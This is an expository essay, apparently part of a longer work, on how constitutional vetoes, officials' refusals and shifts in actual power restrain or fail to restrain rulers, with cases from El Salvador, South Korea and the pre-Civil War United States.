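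Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a shared cause defeats all five at once, such as a threat to the budget that pays them or a fault in AI systems they all get from one supplier. Otherwise, they decide independently as before. The chance that at least one holds is then 0.7 × 0.97, or about 0.68.

Adding veto players hardly helps in that situation. With ten instead of five, the chance rises only to 0.70, and adding more cannot raise it further. With the original five, halving the probability of the shared cause to 0.15 raises the chance to 0.82. A constitution's drafters would often do better to give an existing court its own budget than to create another council whose members the president appoints.

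Examining each veto player separately will not reveal whether their consent is independent. In the example with the shared cause, each player's chance of yielding rose from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose instead that it stays at 0.5, with the shared cause accounting for 0.3 of that. Each player is then as reliable as one of the independent five, but together they stop the amendment with a chance of about 0.70, compared with 0.97 for five independent players.

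These probabilities are only illustrations, and nobody can determine the true figures from a constitution. But people can look for shared causes by asking who appoints each veto player, who pays them, who can remove them and whom they depend on for information.

### Capturing a chamber bloc by bloc

A legislature can also contain several partisan veto players. Suppose the 300-seat chamber has five blocs of 60, each voting as its leader decides. Three blocs have 180 votes, which is enough for an ordinary law but 20 short of two-thirds. An amendment therefore needs four blocs, and any two can block it.

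The table shows what remains after an actor gains control of some blocs. In the last column, each free bloc has an independent 0.5 chance of yielding.

| Blocs captured | Votes held | Further blocs needed for an ordinary law (151) | Further blocs needed for an amendment (200) | Chance that the free blocs still stop the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.81 |
| One | 60 | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
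| Two | 120 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three | 180 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Four | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first capture lowers the chance of stopping the amendment by about 0.12, while the third and fourth lower it by 0.25 each, so the actor has more reason to pay for the last bloc than for the first. After three captures, the amendment fails only if both remaining blocs refuse it. Either leader can then ensure that it passes by selling their bloc's consent, and a leader who expects the other to sell may want to sell first.

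Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters has no effect here, because an amendment would need 225 votes and four blocs already supply 240. Only a threshold above 240 votes would force the actor to win the fifth bloc, and any single bloc could then veto every amendment. When parties are disciplined, changing the threshold matters only if it changes the number of parties required.

Party discipline makes a free bloc harder to break up, but it also makes a captured bloc more useful to whoever controls it. If discipline were looser, an actor who controlled three blocs would need only 20 of the 120 remaining members, or one in six, and could approach them individually. But members of the captured blocs could also defect. If 30 of the 180 refused to follow their leaders, the actor would need 50 votes from elsewhere.

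### El Salvador

El Salvador's constitution required two successive Legislative Assemblies to agree to an amendment. The first could approve it by a simple majority, but the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. On paper these were two separate vetoes, normally with an election between them. Article 248 also prohibited changing the rule that the presidency must alternate between holders.

In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, exactly two-thirds. When the new Assembly met in May, it dismissed the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general. In September the replacement judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term, which lawyers had generally understood the constitution to forbid. Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote.

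The outgoing Assembly then approved an amendment to Article 248 itself on 29 April 2024. Voters had elected its successor nearly three months earlier, so they had no chance to judge the proposal at the polls before the new Assembly ratified it on 29 January 2025, by 57 votes to 3. From then on, a single Assembly could amend the constitution with the votes of three-quarters of its members, or 45 of 60.

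On 31 July 2025 the Assembly used the new procedure to remove the limit on presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. The vote was again 57 to 3. Nuevas Ideas had 54 of the 60 seats, so it could have passed the measure without its allies.

Counting thresholds is misleading in this case. By Tsebelis's method of adding them, the old procedure scores 0.5 + 0.67, or about 1.17, well above the average democracy, and the new one scores 0.75. But the old score already counted the same party twice. Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters did not help the opposition, which held three seats and would have needed 16 to block an amendment. The country lost the old rule's delay, which would have made the re-election amendment wait until voters had elected a new Assembly.

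The court was hardly a separate safeguard either. The Assembly elects supreme court judges by a two-thirds vote and can remove them by the same majority on grounds set out in law. A party with two-thirds of the seats can therefore ratify amendments and also choose the judges who might review them. Under this constitution, both safeguards can fail for the same reason, though this does no harm until one party wins that many seats.

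Bukele was popular, and winning votes is the lawful way to pass a supermajority threshold. His defenders can therefore argue that there was no capture, because voters freely chose his party and knew what he wanted. But Nuevas Ideas won about 70 per cent of the legislative vote and 90 per cent of the seats, after the previous Assembly had cut the number of seats and changed the formula for allocating them. A strictly proportional share of 42 seats would have passed the two-thirds threshold but not the three-quarters one. The Assembly had also dismissed the judges before the public voted on re-election. Since no independent veto player remained in 2025, the case provides no evidence of whether Bukele would have obeyed one.

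Some courts have helped presidents evade term limits instead of enforcing them. Tsebelis describes how Honduras's constitutional judges, under extreme pressure from the president, ruled that the country's term limits violated human rights, although the constitution made those limits unamendable. Bolivia's constitutional court used the same argument in 2017, a year after voters had rejected an amendment to remove the limits. A court that the president controls is worse than no court veto, because it can give the president a legal way around term limits after voters have refused to remove them.

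Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed the amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe serve a second consecutive term, but it struck down his supporters' proposed referendum on a third, partly because it judged that the change would replace the constitution rather than amend it. Uribe was also very popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain why term limits failed in El Salvador. The most obvious difference is that Colombia's court could still rule against the president.

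### When countries abolish the veto itself

An independent veto can still disappear, because people can change the rules that create it. Denmark abolished its upper house in 1953, and Sweden did so in 1970. Belgium ended its upper house's absolute veto in 1995. Until 1987, a third of Finland's single-chamber parliament could suspend a bill until after the next election, and then the country gave up that veto too.

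Strict amendment rules did not prevent the reform. Finland's constitution was fairly hard to amend, but all the veto players in the process came to want the change. Ganghof and Eppner cite a study by Heeß of 88 veto institutions in 38 democracies, which found only weak evidence that constitutional rigidity protects them. Direct election isn't enough to protect a veto either. Voters directly elected both the Finnish parliament and the upper house that Nebraska abolished in 1937.

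Ganghof and Eppner propose that countries abolish or weaken vetoes that obstruct government too often. They studied 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015, eight of which had a veto institution strong enough to stop ordinary laws. They scored each from 0 to 6 for restrictiveness, with points for features such as the power to dismiss the cabinet or immunity from being dissolved.

They regard supermajority rules as more restrictive than a second chamber. In the example of the seven legislators, the second chamber's middle member may also want a four-year term, so the two chambers can often agree. Under a five-vote rule, the decisive legislator is the third or the fifth, who is always some distance from the middle, so a government that has satisfied the middle legislator must still satisfy someone less moderate.

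On this coding, Australia and Germany score 2 and the other six countries score 4. The three countries that did not keep their vetoes, Finland, Sweden and Belgium, are all in the higher group. But so are Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, which kept theirs, and eight cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. Ganghof and Eppner's explanation is that a restrictive veto causes little trouble while the same parties control both bodies. In Italy, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi tried to reduce the Senate's powers. He chose to use simple majorities and a referendum because two-thirds of the senators would not have voted to weaken their own house, but the voters rejected the plan.

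Designers of constitutional safeguards face a tradeoff between a veto body's independence and its survival. A body controlled by the same party as the one it checks is unlikely to provoke its own abolition, but it is also unlikely to stop that party's leader. An independent body can stop the leader, but if it uses its power often, it gives everyone else a reason to remove it. Canada's appointed Senate has an absolute veto over legislation and is widely believed to have kept it by seldom using it.

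A veto that covers only constitutional amendments should cause less resentment than Finland's did, because governments need amendments far less often than ordinary laws. Limiting it to amendments on matters such as elections and the length of terms would reduce conflict further. Rhode Island's veto also covered only amendments, but it applied to every subject, including taxes, and it did not last beyond 1787.

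## Officials and soldiers who can refuse orders

A president who ignores a lost vote still needs people to lock the chamber, arrest the members who object and keep paying the police. The economist Avner Greif built a theory of constitutions on this dependence. In *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) argue that every ruler relies on administrators, meaning anyone who carries out military, financial or legal decisions. The term covers soldiers and clerks as well as feudal lords, private tax collectors, self-governing towns and clans.

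Administrators are better placed than ordinary citizens to punish a ruler because their defiance weakens the state, while citizens who rebel face it at full strength. On this view, constitutional rights reflect who has the power to punish the ruler. Rulers grant rights and political representation to the people whose cooperation they need, because agreed terms reduce conflict with them.

### Whose rights a constitution protects

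In Weingast's game, groups of citizens restrain a ruler by resisting together, so a ruler should fear citizens at large most, and a clear new rule should be able to improve everyone's protection. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* notes that constitutional rules often have no effect on whether officials respect rights. Greif, by contrast with Weingast, expects rights to change when administrative power changes hands, and only those who hold such power to benefit.

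González de Lara and colleagues test this on Venice and England. Venice's free men elected its doge, or ruler, for life, and at first no formal rule limited his power. Doges who tried to become dictators usually tried to neutralise the great clans rather than subdue the people, and it was usually the clans that defeated them. Constitutional rules followed. A council drawn from the leading families gained formal rights by 1143. In 1172, after a doge mishandled a crisis with Byzantium and was murdered, the city set up a Great Council, and a committee of eleven drawn from it chose the doge.

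The leading families then restrained one another by dividing the administration among overlapping councils with short terms and randomly choosing the nominating committees for important offices. This kept the doge in check, but it also united the families enough to dominate everyone else. By about 1300, membership of the Great Council was hereditary and Venice had become an oligarchy.

Greif argues that England's property owners were safe from the Crown well before the settlement of 1688–89 because the Crown could not govern without them. Economic growth had already begun in the sixteenth century, and interest rates and land prices suggest that the risk of property being seized in England was fairly low before, during and after the seventeenth-century conflicts. Property owners were also no more likely than others to oppose the king in the Civil War. After 1688, Parliament was strong enough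 to commit some of the worst violations of property rights in English history, against people who had no role in administration.

This evidence counts against the claim that citizens became secure by coordinating in 1688, but it supports the alternative less well. We cannot tell from low interest rates who was restraining the king. Administrative power is also hard to measure separately from the rights it is supposed to explain, and a researcher who infers one from the other will always find that they match. González de Lara and colleagues admit that they have no theory of when the powerful extend rights to others. The two accounts also overlap, because administrators face a coordination problem too, although they are fewer and more powerful than citizens. González de Lara and colleagues argue that a US president who refused to leave office would struggle to recruit enough administrators,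 since each would expect the others not to cooperate.

### Coups as a guess about the winner

Military coups show how officers behave when they don't know whom the others will obey. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers, rejecting the idea that it is a battle won by the stronger side or an election among officers won by the more popular side.

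Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they did not want to waste their soldiers' lives on a lost cause. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. If unit commanders believe the claim, they join, which makes it true. Singh says in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 weakened their claim by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face is staking his life on success, so viewers have more reason to believe him.

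The stronger side can also lose because of expectations. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that troops were deserting the plotters, who called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey.

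If officers follow whoever seems likely to win, coups led from the top should succeed more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 per cent. The gap fits Singh's theory, although senior officers have other advantages, such as access to the president. Capozza's *When Coups Win* adds that plotters act only when the odds justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore partly reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and it doesn't show how often a randomly chosen order to overthrow a government would succeed.

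Critics also think Singh dismisses belief too quickly. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be winning over the undecided until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt, after which nobody who mattered could support the rebels. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana whose plotters controlled the message but were arrested by loyal middle-ranking officers. But officers who share a belief can also use it to predict what the others will do. A Japanese general who privately favoured the rebels could guess how other generals would act once the emperor had spoken.

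Scholars give two explanations for the failure of Spain's 1981 coup. González de Lara and colleagues credit the army's conscripts, who had gained nothing from the old dictatorship and refused to follow their rebellious officer. Singh credits King Juan Carlos, who appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Both may be right, since soldiers who already disliked the coup would have learned from the king's broadcast that refusing was safe.

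### Why refusal need not be heroic

Suppose a president orders an officer to clear the legislature. The invented figures below show what each response is worth to the officer.

| The officer's response | If the president succeeds | If the president fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys promptly | 2 (promotion) | −10 (prosecution) |
| Obeys slowly | −3 (stalled career) | −2 (awkward questions) |
| Refuses openly | −8 (dismissal and prison) | 0 |

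An officer who thinks the president has an 80 per cent chance of success does best to obey promptly, while one who puts the chance at 20 per cent does best to refuse. Between about 29 and 62 per cent, the best choice is to go slowly, so an uncertain army may neither mutiny nor follow its orders.

The president's chance of success depends on what the other officers do. The president succeeds if they all expect success, because they then all obey, and fails if they all expect failure, because they then all refuse. Officers who refuse need not be braver than officers who obey, but they need some reason to expect the president to fail. If an officer expected an amnesty that reduced the harm from prosecution from 10 to 2, the officer would obey promptly whenever the president's chance of success was above one in six.

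Dragu and Polborn reach a similar result with a model in which officials choose how much effort to make, on a continuous scale. Officials who carry out an illegal policy may face punishment once the ruler loses power, and the harder they all work, the less likely the ruler is to lose it. In a numerical example, officials make an effort of 2 for a legal policy. For an illegal one, there are two stable outcomes, with effort at about 1.88 or about 0.59.

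The ruler in this example is willing to give up one unit of officials' effort to move policy one unit closer to what he wants. If officials will work almost as hard on illegal policies as on legal ones, obeying the law gains him only 0.12 units of effort, so he obeys only when the legal limit is within 0.12 of his preferred policy. If they will work much less on illegal policies, he obeys when the limit is within 1.41. The possible punishments are the same in both cases, so most of the restraint comes from what officials expect of one another. Without any punishment, officials would put 2 units of effort into every policy, and the ruler would have no reason to obey the limit.

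Dragu and Polborn illustrate the difference with the Arab uprisings of 2011. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell when soldiers did not use force against the crowds, while the rulers of Bahrain and Syria, whose soldiers were willing to use it, stayed in power.

### South Korea, December 2024

In late 2024 the opposition held 192 of the 300 seats in South Korea's National Assembly, and President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party held 108. The opposition had been fighting his budget and trying to impeach prosecutors. At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December, Yoon declared emergency martial law on television. General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, then issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

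The constitution does not let a president suspend the legislature under martial law, and it requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members (151) demands it. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 members could reach the chamber and vote.

Police closed the gates for part of the night, and some members, including the Speaker, climbed the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled furniture in the corridors and used fire extinguishers against them. Crowds gathered outside. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew from the building, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4.30 a.m.

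Several officers had slowed the operation. An officer at the Capital Defense Command held up the helicopters' flight clearance for about forty minutes because nobody had told him what they were for. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon telephoned him, said there did not yet seem to be enough members for a vote, and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received a similar order from his commander, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, and told his reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators.

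Impeaching a president takes two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. On 7 December nearly all of Yoon's party boycotted the vote. Only 195 members took part, so the motion failed and nobody counted the ballots. On 14 December all 300 members voted. Of these, 204 voted for impeachment, 85 voted against, and 11 abstained or cast invalid ballots. The vote suspended Yoon from office, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president.

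Han then refused to appoint three judges whom the Assembly had chosen for the Constitutional Court, which would decide Yoon's case. On 27 December the Assembly impeached him too, with 192 votes. Yoon's party argued that impeaching an acting president took 200 votes, as it does for a president, but the Speaker applied the threshold of 151 for a prime minister. The court later restored Han to his post, although most of its judges accepted the Speaker's threshold. On 4 April 2025 the court removed Yoon by eight votes to none, and in June voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, as president.

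Criminal courts have since convicted Yoon and others of insurrection. Yoon was sentenced to life in prison, General Park to 10 years, and Yeo In-hyung, the former head of military counterintelligence, to 18. Under Dragu and Polborn's theory, such sentences should make officers more reluctant to obey similar orders, as long as they don't expect a later president to pardon them.

### What the threshold did and what the soldiers did

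The two-thirds threshold played no part in ending martial law. If the constitution had required 200 votes to lift it, the 190 members in the chamber would have been too few. A supermajority rule protects people when a president needs their votes to act, but it protects the president when they must vote to stop something the president has already done.

Delays and refusals in carrying out orders gave the Assembly time. If soldiers had removed 40 of the 190 members, the remaining 150 would have been one vote short. The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because a colonel who sees a crowd on television has more reason to wait, and the crowd is safer if the soldiers wait.

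The threshold began to matter after the troops had left. Under a simple majority rule, the opposition's 192 votes would have been enough, so the threshold kept Yoon in office for another week. During that week he was still formally commander of the armed forces he had just sent against the Assembly. The threshold also meant that the opposition needed at least eight votes from his party, and it got at least twelve. This probably made it harder to present his removal as one party's revenge, though many of his supporters did so anyway.

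Yoon tried to stop the vote that ended martial law, then obeyed it when it passed. The majority rule arguably bound him, but he would have had little reason to comply if the soldiers had emptied the chamber.

### When soldiers and guards obeyed

In May 1980, South Korea's constitution required the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demanded it. General Chun Doo-hwan, who had taken control of the army in a mutiny five months earlier, had martial law extended to the whole country on 17 May. Assembly members planned to vote on ending it on 20 May, but troops blocked the building's entrance and no vote took place. In the city of Gwangju, paratroopers killed well over a hundred civilians while putting down protests.

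The rule was much the same in both years, so its text cannot explain the different outcomes. In 1980, Chun's group had already arrested the army chief of staff and put its allies in important commands, so officers had good reason to think he would win. Martial law had also been in force in most of the country since the previous October, which made extending it look less like a break with the past. Censors controlled the news, and soldiers in Gwangju heard that communists were behind the protests.

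South Korea was also much poorer in 1980 and had not had a free presidential election for nine years, so comparing 1980 with 2024 can't show how much the soldiers' expectations mattered. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld Chun's life sentence for insurrection, and the president pardoned him that December. The officers of 2024 therefore knew that obeying such an order could lead to prison, but also that a pardon might cut the sentence short.

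Officials also obeyed orders in the later crisis over Yoon's arrest. On 3 January 2025, investigators tried to arrest him at his residence with a court warrant. About 200 guards and soldiers blocked their way, and the investigators left after several hours. Yoon's lawyers had argued that the investigators had no authority over insurrection cases, so the guards had a reason to think they were acting lawfully. On 15 January the police returned in far greater numbers. Some of the guards' leaders still wanted to resist, but many guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested Yoon.

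### What makes refusal work

Refusal is most likely to stop an order that many people must carry out. If ten units must all act and each independently has a 0.9 chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 0.35. Clearing the National Assembly required pilots, air controllers, police and several army units, and delays by a few of them held up the rest. Guarding one residence, by contrast, took 200 people who already worked together. As with veto players, the advantage of needing many units shrinks if they follow one commander's lead.

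The people who receive the order must also be able to see that it is unlawful. Most soldiers can see that dragging legislators out of a vote is unlawful. A clerk will find it much harder to refuse to publish an amendment that passed with 190 votes out of 300 after a court has ruled that 190 is enough. Ambiguity therefore helps a ruler with officials as it does with citizens. Keeping the violation small can help too. In a variation on Dragu and Polborn's example, officials tolerate small violations but are slow to carry out large ones, so the ruler does best by breaking the law slightly.

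Refusal achieves little if the ruler can easily find someone else. Yoon had attended the same high school as his defence minister and his counterintelligence chief, but he could not replace the colonels and captains under them in one night. Chun had five months to install his allies, and Louis-Napoléon had chosen the generals around Paris before his coup of 1851. González de Lara and colleagues describe a slower method, in which rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez took control of their countries' mineral wealth and used it to gain administrative power. Each of these rulers still had to find and pay willing people. AI systems able to do the work might remove that limit.

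## Shifts in power that outrun the constitution

A constitution can be self-enforcing for decades and then stop being so because one strong actor has become richer or better armed. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) explains such changes by distinguishing formal (*de jure*) power from actual (*de facto*) power.

In their theory, the two kinds of power together determine who gets their way today. The winners then choose the economic rules, such as who may own land or trade abroad, and those rules influence who will later be rich and so have actual power. The winners can also rewrite the political rules, which changes who will have formal power.

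This cycle usually favours the group that is already rich, because it can use its wealth to keep the rules that made it rich. A new technology or a change in foreign trade can break the cycle by enriching people outside the ruling group. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that in England, until the sixteenth century, only rival claimants to the throne could match the king's actual power. Changes in the land market and the growth of Atlantic trade then enriched landowners and merchants, who went on to challenge the Crown.

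In this theory, a group strong enough to ignore the constitution may still rewrite it because its actual power is usually temporary. Chile's army overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973 in unusually favourable conditions. There was a world economic crisis, the plotters could sideline officers who opposed them, and the US government welcomed the coup. The generals could not count on such conditions returning, and in 1980 General Augusto Pinochet rewrote the constitution to try to preserve the army's influence. Its unelected senators helped the right block reforms long after he had left the presidency. Supermajority rules suit this purpose well, because a group that expects to shrink can set the threshold so that the minority it expects to become can still block changes.

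Conversely, a group that loses formal power can make up for it with actual power. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008) models an elite that can partly or even fully offset a democratic reform by investing in actual power. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, but white landowners kept most of the land and regained control through violence, fraud and eventually new state constitutions. *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, uses the South as its main case to explain how economic institutions can outlast the political institutions around them.

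### Three players and a threshold

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied who survives when members of a ruling group can remove one another. Suppose a junta has three members, with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half the total strength can remove the others, who then lose everything. The survivors share power in proportion to their strength, and nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on a partner later.

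In a group of three members with strengths 3, 4 and 5, no member can act alone, because even the strongest has only 5 of the total 12. Any two could remove the third. But if the two stronger members removed the weakest, the strongest would have more than half of the remaining strength and would remove the other. The member with strength 4 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three survive.

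If the 5 grows to 8 while the others stay the same, it has more than half of the new total of 15 and rules alone. Growing only to 7 would change nothing, since 7 is exactly half of 14.

Raising the threshold to two-thirds has mixed effects:

| Strengths | Removal takes more than half | Removal takes two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | All three survive | The 5 and one partner can remove the third |
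| 3, 4 and 8 | The 8 rules alone | All three survive |
| 3, 4 and 14 | The 14 rules alone | The 14 rules alone |

A higher threshold can protect fewer players. With the original strengths, a group now needs 8 of the 12 units of strength. The players with strengths 4 and 5 have 9 together, so they can remove the 3. Neither would then have two-thirds of the remaining 9, so the threshold that protects them from each other also makes it safe to remove the 3. The 5 and the 3 have exactly 8 together and could remove the 4 just as safely. The 5 would prefer this, because it would hold five-eighths of the remaining strength instead of five-ninths.

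When the player with strength 5 has grown to 8, the two-thirds rule protects everyone. That player needs 10 of the total 15 to remove another, so it needs a partner. But once the third player was gone, it would hold at least two-thirds of the remaining strength and could remove the partner too, so neither of the others will help it. It can act alone only once its strength reaches 14, twice that of the other two combined.

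In the model, the supermajority rule describes how much strength it actually takes to remove a player. This would fit a junta whose members had fortresses that could hold out against a somewhat larger force. A written two-thirds rule would not stop a player of strength 8 from defeating players of strengths 3 and 4 together.

Growth can also make a member a target. Suppose a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins the original three, and removal again takes more than half. The three have 12 of the 22, enough to remove the newcomer, and they would be safe from one another afterwards. If they expect the newcomer to grow beyond 12, they must act now or lose the chance. They would have no reason to believe a promise that it would never use its strength against them.

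### The promise a rising side cannot make

The political scientist Robert Powell explained why such promises fail. His *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a foreseeable shift in power can cause a fight that leaves both sides worse off, even if neither is mistaken about the other's strength.

This example simplifies his argument to two periods. A governing party and a rising rival divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the two prizes together are worth 1.9 today. If the party fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning both prizes and loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.04.

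The most the rival can give the party today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival makes a final offer, and it will offer only what the party could get by fighting then, again at a cost of 0.1. If the party's chance of winning falls by 0.3, to 0.3, fighting in the second period will be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, or 0.18 today. The best deal is then worth 1.18, more than the 1.04 from fighting now, so the party accepts it. If its chance falls by 0.5, to 0.1, fighting in the second period will be worth nothing, so the rival will offer nothing. The best deal is then worth 1.00, less than the 1.04 from fighting now, so the party fights.

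Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the party all of today's prize and a tenth of tomorrow's. It would be worth 1.09 to the party and 0.81 to the rival, which could expect only 0.66 from a fight. But once the second period comes, the rival has no reason to hand over the tenth. Its leaders may sincerely intend to, but the party would be relying on their goodwill, or that of their successors, when they could break the promise without penalty. The declining side may therefore strike first even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

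Either of two changes to the example could prevent the fight. If fighting cost 0.2, it would be worth only 0.94 to the party, which would then take the deal. If the party made the final offer instead, it could keep 0.2 of the second prize, because the rival could get only 0.8 by fighting. The deal would then be worth 1.18 to the party, even after a fall of 0.5. A constitution could give a declining group a similar advantage, such as a veto over how the government divides its revenue, but the rival would have to respect it after becoming much stronger.

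Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. For patient players in a long contest that would destroy a fifth of everything, that threshold is a shift of 0.25 in the chance of winning. A fall of 0.5 exceeds the threshold if it happens in one step, but not if it is spread over three equal steps. Bargaining is therefore harder when power shifts suddenly, as it might after a breakthrough in AI, than when it shifts gradually.

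Conceding a source of power can also cause conflict. Powell considers two states bargaining over territory, where each concession makes the other side stronger. If power shifts smoothly with each piece of land, the weaker state can keep conceding land without a war. If one piece, such as a mountain pass, would greatly increase the other side's chance of winning, the weaker state may fight to keep it. A supermajority rule creates a similar sudden shift in formal power. In the 300-seat chamber, an opposition party with 110 seats can lose nine of them and still block an amendment, but if it loses ten it cannot. Losing the tenth seat matters much more to the party than losing the ninth, although its actual power may hardly change.

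Powell applies the same logic to factions within a country. Suppose the faction in power takes 80 per cent of national income and the other gets 20. In peacetime the ruling faction has an even chance of keeping power, so it expects half of national income. Starting a war would destroy a tenth of that income, and the country would have a 0.8 chance of winning. Defeat would leave both factions with nothing, but victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of keeping power to 0.9. On average, war would leave the country with only 72 per cent of its peacetime income, but the ruling faction would get about 53 per cent, slightly more than it expects in peace. If the constitution reliably guaranteed the other faction 35 per cent, the ruling faction would expect only about 45 per cent from war and would keep the peace.

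### The Senate balance between free and slave states

The United States had an informal veto that disappeared in this way. In *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998), Barry Weingast argues that slaveholders felt secure in the Union for three decades because there were as many slave states as free ones. Each state has two senators, so a united South could stop most legislation in the Senate, although the vice-president could break a tie.

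The South needed this veto because its share of the House of Representatives, where seats follow population, was shrinking. The slave states had 90 of the 213 seats after the census of 1820 and 90 of 234 after the census of 1850. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, making twelve of each. It then kept the numbers roughly level by admitting states in pairs, such as Arkansas in 1836 and Michigan in 1837. By 1848 there were fifteen of each. The House voted in 1846 and again in 1847 to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico, but the Senate did not pass the ban either time.

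In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state with no slave state to balance it. That year Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina argued that the North had destroyed the equilibrium between the sections, and he asked for a constitutional amendment to restore it, but none followed. Little land remained where new slave states seemed likely, so southerners could expect to fall further behind. By 1860 free states outnumbered slave states eighteen to fifteen.

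Article V still protected slavery. With fifteen slave states opposed, the country would have needed 45 free states to reach the three-quarters required to abolish it. But slaveholders had lost their hold on ordinary legislation and appointments. Without an amendment, a hostile majority could now bar slavery from the western territories and choose judges and postmasters who opposed it.

For another ten years the South also had protection through the Democratic Party, which needed southern votes to win national elections. From 1832 the party's conventions required a two-thirds vote to nominate a presidential candidate, so southern delegates could block anyone they distrusted. In 1860 this rule helped split the party. Delegates from the Lower South walked out of the convention in Charleston, which then ruled that a nominee still needed 202 of the original 303 votes. Stephen Douglas of Illinois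 never got much more than half of the 303. When the convention met again in Baltimore, more southerners left, and the remaining delegates nominated Douglas by requiring only two-thirds of the votes cast.

The southern Democrats ran their own candidate, and the Republican Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote. He would have won even if all his opponents' votes had gone to one candidate, because he had outright majorities in enough northern states. The South still had its veto within the Democratic Party, but the party could no longer win the presidency.

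Seven states seceded before Lincoln took office. He had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, and in early 1861 both houses of Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from doing so, but none of the seven came back. This fits Powell's account of a declining side that acts before it gets weaker and does not trust the other's promises. The nearly four million enslaved people had no say in any of these bargains.

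However, many secessionists doubted that the North would fight a long war. They may have seceded partly because they underestimated how hard it would fight, which in Powell's terms is a problem of information rather than commitment. Weingast's account also has to explain why the slave states behaved so differently, since all fifteen had lost the same veto. Seven seceded before fighting began at Fort Sumter in April 1861, four seceded afterward, and four never did.

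The historian Michael Holt argues instead, in *The Political Crisis of the 1850s* (1978), that competition between the Democrats and the Whigs had kept a decades-old dispute over slavery within ordinary politics. When the Whig party collapsed, many voters lost faith that elections offered them a real choice. The Lower South, where party competition had become weakest, seceded first. In the Upper South, where an organised opposition survived, voters could still hope to win elections in their own states.

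Holt better explains which states left first, though slavery explains part of the pattern. Nearly half the people in the first seven states to secede were enslaved, compared with about one in seven in the four slave states that stayed. Weingast better explains why slaveholders cared so much about the admission of distant states. Eric Foner's *Free Soil, Free Labor, Free Men* (1970) adds a motive that these models tend to leave out. Many Republicans believed that slavery degraded free workers and threatened the society they wanted, so they did not see the quarrel simply as a contest over shares.

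### Mass armies and the right to vote

Changes in warfare have also shifted actual power towards ordinary people. Aristotle observed in the *Politics* that places suited to cavalry tended to have oligarchies, because only the rich could keep horses, while light infantry and navies favoured democracy. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski generalised this in *Military Organization and Society* (1954), arguing that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population takes part in war.

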